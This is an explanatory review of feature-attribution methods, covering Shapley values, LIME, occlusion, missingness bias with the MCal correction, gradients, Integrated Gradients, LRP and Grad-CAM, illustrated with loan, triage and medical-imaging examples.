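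They tested marginal and conditional scores in two settings. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features and moved them to the average value one at a time, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, since a feature's marginal score in a linear model equals the change in output from moving it to its average. For biological discovery, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response caused by 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. They note that the elastic net, another common linear model, already spreads weight over correlated genes, so the advantage depends partly on the model. Conditional scores can also credit a gene that is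 merely correlated with a causal one.

Marginal scores are therefore better for finding out which inputs a particular model uses, provided that its outputs on unusual combinations are not erratic. They are also much easier to compute, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, because conditional replacement requires estimates of how every set of features depends on every other. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, default to marginal replacement. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which reports this default, develops methods for conditional scores but calls the choice between the two "not a settled matter". Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report which version they used.

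Generated infill raises the same dispute for images, because it replaces the removed region with content that fits the rest of the image. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If a method removes the snow, the infill network generates snow again, because snow fits the husky and the winter landscape that remain. The output hardly changes, so the method attributes almost no importance to the snow, although the classifier depends on it. In the fever example, conditional replacement likewise restores the fever box exactly from the temperature box, so removing the only feature the model uses has no effect. Infill is therefore a poor way to look for a shortcut that can be predicted from the rest of the image.

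### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for the systematic distortion that masking causes in a model's outputs. In one example, blacking out parts of a photograph of a flatworm changed the label given by the classifier ResNet-50 to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the missing parts were the most important, the least important or random. The classifier seems to have based these labels on the pattern of black squares. Across many photographs, masking a quarter of the image was enough to make the network's labels largely unrelated to what remained.

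The bias also affects attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight mask colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. The regions agreed little more than random selections would. The researchers then used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. When they dropped patches instead of painting over them, the predicted label mostly stayed the same or changed to a related one. The LIME explanations also agreed perfectly across colours, but only because dropping patches involves no colour.

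The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often the model chooses each class on masked and on clean inputs. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

bias = D_KL(p_masked ‖ p_clean) = Σ_c p_masked(c) × log [p_masked(c) / p_clean(c)]

Here p_masked(c) is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p_clean(c) is the same share for clean inputs. Suppose a model labels half of its clean scans "tumor" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy". With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias would be 0 if masking left the shares unchanged.

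The measure is coarse. If masking turned equal numbers of "tumor" labels into "healthy" and "healthy" labels into "tumor", the bias would be 0 despite the errors. The formula also counts a change to "healthy" as bias when the mask hides the tumour, even though "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. In a study of brain scans by Sridhar and colleagues, masking irrelevant regions flipped a correct "tumor" to "healthy". They partly addressed the problem of hidden tumours by not masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted.

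### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Researchers had mostly treated missingness bias as a flaw deep in the network that calls for retraining or a different architecture. Sridhar and colleagues tried a much smaller correction, MCal, which they published in March 2026. It adjusts only the logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The procedure is as follows:

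1. Mask random parts of a set of inputs, and run the original model on the clean and masked versions.
2. For each pair, record the masked version's logits, z, and the class that the model chose for the clean version.
3. Find a matrix W and a vector b such that the corrected logits, Wz + b, favour the class chosen for the clean version. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
4. Repeat this for different masking rates, such as 1/16 or 2/16 of the image.
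5. When LIME or SHAP runs the model on a masked input, apply the correction for the nearest rate.

For the brain scans, which have four classes, each correction consists of only 20 numbers, and fitting them takes little computation. The fitting problem is convex, so the optimisation cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. MCal needs no correct diagnoses because its target is the model's own output on the clean input, but for the same reason it reproduces the model's mistakes.

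Sridhar and colleagues tested a vision transformer on three sets of medical images and a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two sets of medical exam questions. They compared MCal with simple substitutes (the dataset's mean colour for images, deletion for words), with blocking the network's attention to the missing parts, and with retraining on masked inputs. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better).

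| Dataset | Uncorrected | Simple substitute | Attention blocked | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.009 |

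MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. The simple substitutes were unreliable and sometimes increased the bias. Blocking attention helped much less on the medical images than Jain and colleagues' results with dropped patches would suggest. The experiment did not test generated infill, so it does not show whether MCal would beat a good infill network.

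The comparison with retraining slightly favors MCal, which used a separate correction for each masking rate, while a single retrained model had to handle all of them. With one correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining. At every masking rate Sridhar and colleagues plotted, the corrected models were at least roughly as accurate as the originals, and often more accurate. This is evidence against the possibility that the correction only restored the class frequencies without improving individual outputs.

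When everything in the brain scans was masked except the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, the corrected model also retained more of its confidence. In a small trial with GPT-4o-mini on an exam question about a drug's side effects, the correction raised the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity, and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only gives a location. These score changes make the explanation more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

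*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* introduced a related method, ReCalX, which adjusts a model's confidence on altered inputs to match its actual accuracy. The paper proves that unreliable probabilities on such inputs directly reduce the quality of explanations.

### Which model the corrected scores describe

One objection to MCal is that LIME and SHAP then explain the corrected model instead of the original. Suppose the original model's tumour logit minus its healthy logit is 2 on a clean scan, −1 with an irrelevant edge blacked out, and −2 with the tumour blacked out. Masking the edge lowers the difference by 3 and masking the tumour lowers it by 4, so they look almost equally important. If the correction adds 2 to the difference for masked scans, the drops become 1 and 2. The tumour now looks twice as important as the edge, and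 the scan with the black edge is labelled "tumour" again. But the original model answers "healthy" when the edge is black, and a hospital that receives badly cropped scans needs to know that.

Hase and colleagues considered the same issue for models in general. They write that when a given trained model's confidence falls, the change in features is unambiguously the cause, and that if masked inputs had been familiar, "we would be talking about a different model". They still think that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs mislead people, who expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data and not the chance effects of its random seed. On this view, the uncorrected scores accurately measure how the trained model responds to the changed features, but few users mean to ask about that.

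Sridhar and colleagues intend the corrected model to replace the original, and if a hospital does that, the scores describe the model that produced the diagnosis. The objection still applies if the hospital keeps the original and uses the correction only to draw heatmaps. This is true even if the two models are similarly accurate on clean inputs, because they can still disagree about individual patients. The correction can also change which regions rank highest, because the matrix W mixes the logits of different classes and evidence for one type of tumour can enter the score for another. An auditor who has to report on the original model can compute the scores with and without the correction. If a region ranks highly in only one set, its importance depends on how the auditor treats the mask.

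## Scoring features by perturbing the input: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

An analyst first chooses the features and what replaces them when they are removed. The model can then be run on any combination of present and removed features, and perturbation methods use some of those outputs to compute one score per feature. These methods don't need access to the model's internals, so they also work on a hosted system whose parameters outsiders cannot see.

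To see how the methods differ, suppose a lender's model outputs 1 to refuse a loan and 0 to grant it. It refuses an applicant who has high debt (cue A) and a missed payment (cue B). Removing a cue means replacing it with a clean value, such as low debt. The model could be an OR model, which refuses if either cue is present, or an AND model, which refuses only if both are.

| Cues present | OR model | AND model |
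|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both models reject this applicant, but paying off her debt would get her the loan only under the AND model.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = v(all features) − v(all features except i).

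With M features this takes M + 1 queries, one for the intact input and one for each removal.

The occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus moves a grey square across an image and records how the classifier's output changes at each position. They used it to test whether the classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. The positions can overlap, which gives a finer map but requires running the network more times. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 169 positions on an image of 224 × 224 pixels. In their photograph of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer responded to the lettering, but the label depended most on the wheel. Part of an image can therefore strongly activate a feature without having the largest effect on the network's output.

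In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the same idea to words. They erased each word and scored it by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. A negative score means that the model does better without the word. One review in their data praises "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and "bonehead" scored −0.82. Such scores help engineers find errors, but they require the correct label, which a clinician with a new patient doesn't have. They are also hard to compare between models. For example, "masterpiece" scored 104 in one network and 3.3 in another. Part of that gap may come from dividing by the original log-likelihood, which is close to zero when the model is already confident in the correct label.

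In the loan example, leave-one-out gives both cues a score of 0 under the OR model, because when either is removed, the other still produces a refusal. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this problem with a small network whose output stops rising once one of its two inputs is on. Under the AND model, both cues score 1, so they sum to 2 although the output rose only from 0 to 1.

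These scores correctly show the applicant what would happen if she changed only one thing. They are a poor guide to what the model used, because a model that ignored debt and missed payments would also produce scores of 0 for both.

### LIME

LIME removes many features at once. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Make N masked versions of the input by removing features at random.
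2. Run the model on each version.
3. Give each version a weight that rises with its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the outputs from the features present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₙ πₙ (yₙ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzₙⱼ)² + penalty,

where yₙ is the output for masked version n, πₙ is its weight, and zₙⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not. The penalty keeps the surrogate simple. Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called Lasso to select a few features and then fitted coefficients for those alone. The default image version uses ridge regression instead, which keeps every feature and shrinks the coefficients slightly.

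LIME queries the model N times, once for each perturbed sample, regardless of the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one image took about ten minutes. They also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested showing users how well the surrogate fits.

A formula called the kernel sets the weights. For the image version, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight depends only on the share t of superpixels that the mask hides:

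π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²).

The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default. At that width, an image with a tenth of its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden has 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden has 0.02.

LIME is less local than this description suggests. The image version hides each superpixel with probability one half, so for an image with 60 superpixels, about 97% of the masked versions have between 22 and 38 hidden, and almost none closely resemble the original. The surrogate therefore mostly describes how the model responds to images with about half their superpixels hidden. The original algorithm also chooses at random how many features to keep, which spreads the samples more evenly between those close to the original input and those far from it.

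With a very wide kernel, all masks count equally, as in the shape-detector example. The same formula applies, so each cue's coefficient is twice the gap between the mean output with the cue and the mean output overall. This is 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/2 under OR and 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2 under AND. With a very narrow kernel, the fit depends mostly on the intact input and the inputs with one cue removed, and the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores, 0 for OR and 1 for AND.

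Whether a given width is narrow or wide depends on the number of features. If the loan model has only these two features, the default width and no penalty give each cue a score of about 0.001 under OR and 0.999 under AND. If A and B are two superpixels out of 60, the same width gives about 0.49 and 0.51. The default width can therefore produce scores close to leave-one-out on one input and close to an average over all masks on another.

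### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. In feature attribution, the players are the input features. Each feature's credit is the change in the model's output when that feature is restored, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be restored.

The two cues in the loan example can be added in two orders. Under the OR model, the first cue raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under the AND model, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each cue comes first in one order and second in the other, so each scores 1/2 in both models.

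Many orders share the same comparison, so the average also has a formula over sets:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S that exclude feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Four axioms determine these values uniquely:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output.
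- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same score.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* derives the same Shapley values from a different set of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. With either set, the values are unique only for a given value function v, which depends on how the analyst removes features.

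For the loan models, completeness and symmetry are enough to determine the Shapley values. The output rises by 1 and the two cues are interchangeable, so each cue must get 1/2. The values are therefore the same for both models, and more computation would not change that.

### KernelSHAP and the cost in queries

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features. That is 1,024 queries for ten features and more than a million for twenty. One approximation averages over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, instead fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but without a penalty and with these weights:

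π(S) = (M − 1) / [(M choose |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)].

With four features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 1/4 to a set of one or three features and 1/8 to a set of two. Its weights are highest for inputs with almost everything present or almost everything removed, whereas LIME's rise steadily towards the intact input. KernelSHAP's formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two inputs and so guarantees completeness.

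Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every combination of features. In the OR model, either cue alone gives 1. The surrogate has to give 0 with no cue and 1 with both, so the closest fit assigns 1/2 to each cue. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of masks, so its results are estimates, and Sarpong and Commey note that they have both bias and variance.

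| Method | Queries for M features | For 60 features |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | M + 1 | 61 |
| LIME | N, chosen by the user | 1,000 by default for images |
| KernelSHAP | N, chosen by the user | often hundreds or thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᴹ | about 10¹⁸ |

If the removal method averages over 100 replacement values, each figure in the table grows a hundredfold.

LIME with a wide kernel gives the same scores as Shapley values for two features, but not in general. If a model refuses only when three cues are all present, each cue has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a wide-kernel LIME coefficient of 1/4. The LIME scores then sum to 3/4, although the output rises by 1.

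### How cues combine

| Score | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each cue | 0 | 1 |
| LIME with a very wide kernel, each cue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, each cue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pairwise interaction | −1 | +1 |

A third model could add half a point of risk for each cue instead of refusing anyone outright. Its Shapley values would also be 1/2 and 1/2. From these two scores, an applicant cannot tell whether fixing one problem would reverse a refusal, leave it in place or halve the risk score.

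The pairwise interaction supplies what is missing:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

For the OR model, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the cues are redundant. For the AND model, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because the cues work only together. For the model that adds half a point per cue, it is 0.

Interactions between features can even give a feature's score opposite signs under different methods. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, because removing either raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley value of each is +1, the average of its effects when added first (+5) and second (−3). When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit, the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with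 the other methods compared. This agreement is evidence that Shapley values are plausible to people, but a doctor who wants to know how treating the cough would change the score needs the leave-one-out value of −3.

With more than two features, the interaction between A and B can depend on which others are present, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets of the remaining features. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 1,770 for 60 features. Pairwise scores still don't describe every rule. For example, if a model refuses only when A, B and a third cue are all present, the interaction between A and B is 0 without the third cue and +1 with it.

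### Saturated probabilities

Real models rarely output exactly 0 or 1, but their probabilities often come close, and then a large loss of evidence may barely change them. The last step of a typical classifier compresses an unbounded internal score into the range from 0 to 1. Computing the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes this compression. In Delaunay's example with two redundant cues, removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, while leave-one-out on the probability gives the removed cue a score of less than 0.05.

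The choice of scale also affects whether cues count as redundant. Suppose that removing the second cue lowers the log-odds by another 1.7, to 1.1. On the log-odds scale, each cue then contributes 1.7 regardless of the other, so the interaction is 0 and the cues are independent. The probability with neither cue is 0.750, so on the probability scale the interaction is 0.989 − 0.943 − 0.943 + 0.750, or about −0.15, and the cues count as redundant.

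Delaunay shows the effect on a synthetic triage note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, which also mentions that he wears glasses and came by ambulance at a relative's insistence. A small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed this by less than 0.01, so leave-one-out ranked "minutes" first and put "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" among the top five. LIME ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest, as did KernelSHAP on the log-odds. KernelSHAP on the probability ranked "slurred" first but "ambulance" second. This ranking looks less sensible to a clinician, although the model may well respond to "ambulance".

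### Tests with planted rules

A single note cannot show which ranking is right, because nobody knows which words the model used. Delaunay therefore gave the model rules that specified which words should matter. The notes described minor complaints, such as a sunburn, and contained code words like "saffron". In the question, Delaunay instructed the model to treat any note with the code word as an emergency, whatever the symptoms. Other versions of the rule required either of two words, any of three, or both of two. A near-miss version added a decoy, such as "satin" next to "velvet". The explanation methods removed words only from the note, and Delaunay used only cases in which the model had obeyed the rule.

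The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were real code words, pooled over six models. For a rule with two code words, for example, Delaunay looked at the two highest-ranked words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
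| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One word, with a decoy | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The methods perform differently on the OR rules, as the loan example would suggest. Leave-one-out does better than its score of exactly 0 in that example would imply, because real outputs still change a little when one of two sufficient words is removed. LIME does worst when any of three words is enough, probably because the output falls only if all three are missing, which happens in few masks, and those masks tend to have low weights. KernelSHAP gives high weight to notes with almost every word removed, where one code word can raise the output from near 0 to near 1.

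Using log-odds instead of probabilities made almost no difference to the ranking of single words. It did matter for pairwise interactions, which Delaunay computed among the five top-ranked words of each note, using 32 queries. The method succeeded if it found both the right pair and the right sign. Switching from probabilities to log-odds raised the success rate from 87.7% to 97.5% for two-word OR rules and from 82.5% to 96.3% for three-word OR rules, but lowered it from 100% to 91.1% for AND rules.

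The AND result occurs because the probability of an emergency is close to 0 without both code words, and log-odds exaggerate tiny differences near 0. A change from 0.0001 to 0.001 is negligible as a probability, but it raises the log-odds by 2.3, more than losing a real cue changes them in the saturation example. Log-odds therefore magnify noise near 0, although the differences they magnify near 1 are real evidence.

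An analyst would have to know the type of rule before choosing a scale. Delaunay proposes identifying the type with the four queries of the interaction formula, with every other word removed. This gave the correct sign in 98 to 100% of cases, but the test started from the true pair of code words. An analyst would first have to find that pair, and the test would miss a rule that needs three words.

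The planted rules are also cleaner than most text. Each type of rule had only 12 to 27 distinct notes, and the models were given the rule explicitly. On 60 sentence pairs from a standard language-inference dataset and 40 synthetic triage notes, scoring in log-odds instead of probability did not consistently help. Each version of KernelSHAP was slightly better at finding words whose removal lowered the quantity it scored, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both versions clearly beat leave-one-out.

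Leave-one-out nevertheless scored higher on one measure of plausibility. For one small model's triage levels, 55% of the words leave-one-out ranked highest fell in sentences that stated real clinical signs, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random ranking. A clinician who judged the methods by this overlap would prefer leave-one-out, although it was the less faithful method.

The linear surrogates also fitted poorly. On yes-or-no questions about the sentence pairs, the median surrogate reproduced only about 3% of the weighted variation in the probabilities. Completeness guarantees that the scores sum to the right total, even when adding them up poorly predicts the model's output on any other combination of words.

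### Why two runs can disagree

KernelSHAP samples its masks at random, as LIME does, so its rankings can also vary between runs on the same input. The models in Delaunay's study returned identical outputs for identical inputs, so the variation came entirely from the masks. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if the output is linear in the features, KernelSHAP is exact once the sampled masks vary enough to separate the features' effects. Runs therefore disagree because the model is non-linear and each sample of masks covers different combinations of features.

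*Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. A doctor who saw one of these lists could not tell which two entries were largely due to chance. Lasso probably makes the problem worse, because it has to select a few features and can pick spurious ones. *OptiLIME* (2020) also identifies random sampling as the main source of the instability, and reports that practitioners are often unaware of it.

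More samples help. Delaunay measured the rank correlation between rankings from smaller samples and rankings from 1,024 masks.

| Masks | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 512 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

These averages cover only ten inputs, and they measure stability rather than accuracy because the reference is itself a sample. Even so, doubling the queries from 256 to 512 brought a smaller improvement than doubling them from 128 to 256.

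Users can measure the remaining uncertainty by repeating the run with different random masks. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate it for KernelSHAP with less computation. If the method never draws the same combination twice, the sampling error reaches zero once it has tried them all, and statistical techniques for finite populations can estimate the error remaining before then. Few heatmaps come with error bars, although readers could use them to check whether the gap between the first and fifth features is larger than the sampling error.

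Taking more samples does not show which kernel width to use, because the estimates for different widths converge to different values. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size for two decision trees and found that LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, attributes such differences to the kernel, which determines how the features share non-linear effects.

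A narrower kernel also worsens the sampling problem, since fewer masked inputs get substantial weight. The sample size in Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee depends on the number of superpixels and on a factor of exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. This factor is about 55 at a width of 1 and about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default of 0.25.

*Green LIME* explains that strongly curved models need a small neighbourhood, but the curvature can vary across the input space, and users seldom know it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) therefore treats sensitivity to such settings as a source of uncertainty separate from the random samples. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best available strategy was to try several neighbourhood widths and see whether the explanations made sense, which the paper describes as open to error and bias. An analyst who does this selects the most plausible explanation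 and may discard the one that would have revealed the model's reliance on a shortcut.

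## Scoring features from inside the network: gradients, relevance propagation, activation maps and attention

Perturbation methods need many queries because they use only a model's outputs. Anyone with the model's parameters can also read its intermediate values, and can often score every pixel or token with one forward and one backward pass. Methods that use the network's internals differ in which quantity they use, so their heatmaps of the same input can differ widely.

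### Gradients

The plain gradient scores feature i by

sᵢ = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ.

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, calculates the scores of all features together by working back from the output one layer at a time. For colour photographs, Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. In text, each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, each with its own gradient. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) combine these gradients into one score per token by adding up their absolute values or their squares.

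A gradient measures sensitivity. To get closer to a contribution, many researchers multiply it by the feature's value:

sᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's weight wᵢ, so gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly how much the output falls when xᵢ is set to 0.

Neural networks are not linear, and both scores fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

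f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, a common building block of networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have done it. In an image classifier that is confident of its answer, the decisive pixels may get low scores for the same reason, and irrelevant ones then stand out.

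Gradient heatmaps also tend to look speckled, because the gradient can change abruptly between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages it over n copies of the input with random noise εₖ added:

sᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ.

SmoothGrad requires a backward pass for every noisy copy, and its scores depend on the chosen amount of noise. In the example above, a copy has a gradient of 1 only if the noise pushes x below 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, this happens in about 2% of copies, so the score is about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, the score is about 0.16. Arras and colleagues left SmoothGrad out of their comparison partly because users who don't already know the right explanation have no criterion for choosing such settings.

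### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input, including the stretch where the output was still rising. For a baseline x′, the score is

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the line consists of copies of the photograph that get steadily brighter. The integral is the average gradient over these copies.

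For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with input 2 and baseline 0, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), as completeness requires.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points. With 5 steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them, so the score is 2 × 2/5, or 0.8. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. Because of completeness, a sum of scores that falls short of the change in output means that the program used too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

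*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, since each score is a share of a known change in output. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together for −3%. Plain gradients cannot be read as shares of the output in this way.

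Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. The same calculation along a curved path would also meet it, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods that average over several paths can also give such features equal scores. Shapley values with a fixed baseline, for instance, average over all the paths that switch one feature at a time.

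The scores have helped to expose faults in networks. One network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In another network, used for chemistry, several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led Sundararajan and colleagues to discover that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

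The choice of baseline can change every score, and the path from the baseline to the input is also a weakness. In text models, the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero. Neither this baseline nor most points between it and a real embedding correspond to a word, so the scores include the network's response to inputs it never received in training. Perturbation scores have the same problem when a mask is unfamiliar to the network.

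### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, until it reaches the input. LRP calls these shares relevance. Suppose that neuron j receives the value xᵢ from neuron i through a connection of weight wᵢⱼ, so that i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The standard rule is

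Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ,

where zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each input thus gets relevance in proportion to its contribution.

For example, a neuron in a triage model might have two inputs with values 2 and 1 and weights 1.5 and −1. The inputs contribute 3 and −1, which add up to 2. If the neuron's relevance is 0.8 and ε is negligible, the inputs receive 3/2 × 0.8 = 1.2 and −1/2 × 0.8 = −0.4, which again sum to 0.8. A ReLU passes its relevance back unchanged.

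The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9, for example, sum to 0.1, and the shares become 24 and −23.2. Setting ε to 0.1 halves both shares, but their sum also falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so half of the relevance is lost. Constant terms in the network, called biases, absorb relevance too. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores therefore match the output score exactly only if all biases are zero.

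LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, but it needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer. It also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two small networks whose outputs match on every input but whose LRP scores differ, because one subtracts a constant before a ReLU and the other after it.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is designed for convolutional networks, which scan an image for learned patterns. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer and proceeds as follows:

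1. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every value in every feature map Aᵏ.
2. Average the gradients over the Z positions of each map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted maps at each position and set negative totals to zero: Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

If two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.25, a position where their values are 2 and 1 scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. A position where their values are 1 and 4 scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, which is set to 0, so the heatmap shows it as blank even though it counts against the class.

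The grid is coarse before enlargement. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions, so the colours of all 50,176 pixels come from 49 numbers. Each number stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. If the image is an X-ray of an area 35 cm wide, each square is 5 cm wide. Interpolation fills in the pixels between the centres of neighbouring squares. If two neighbours have scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the display shows a smooth rise between them, although the network computed none of the values in between.

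A radiologist may read the brightest point of such a heatmap as the location of a finding. Interpolation puts that point near the centre of a square, and a 1 cm opacity at the edge of the square could be 2 cm away. A small hospital marker and the tissue beside it can fall in the same square, and enlarging the heatmap will not separate them. Displaying the 49 squares without smoothing would at least make this limit visible.

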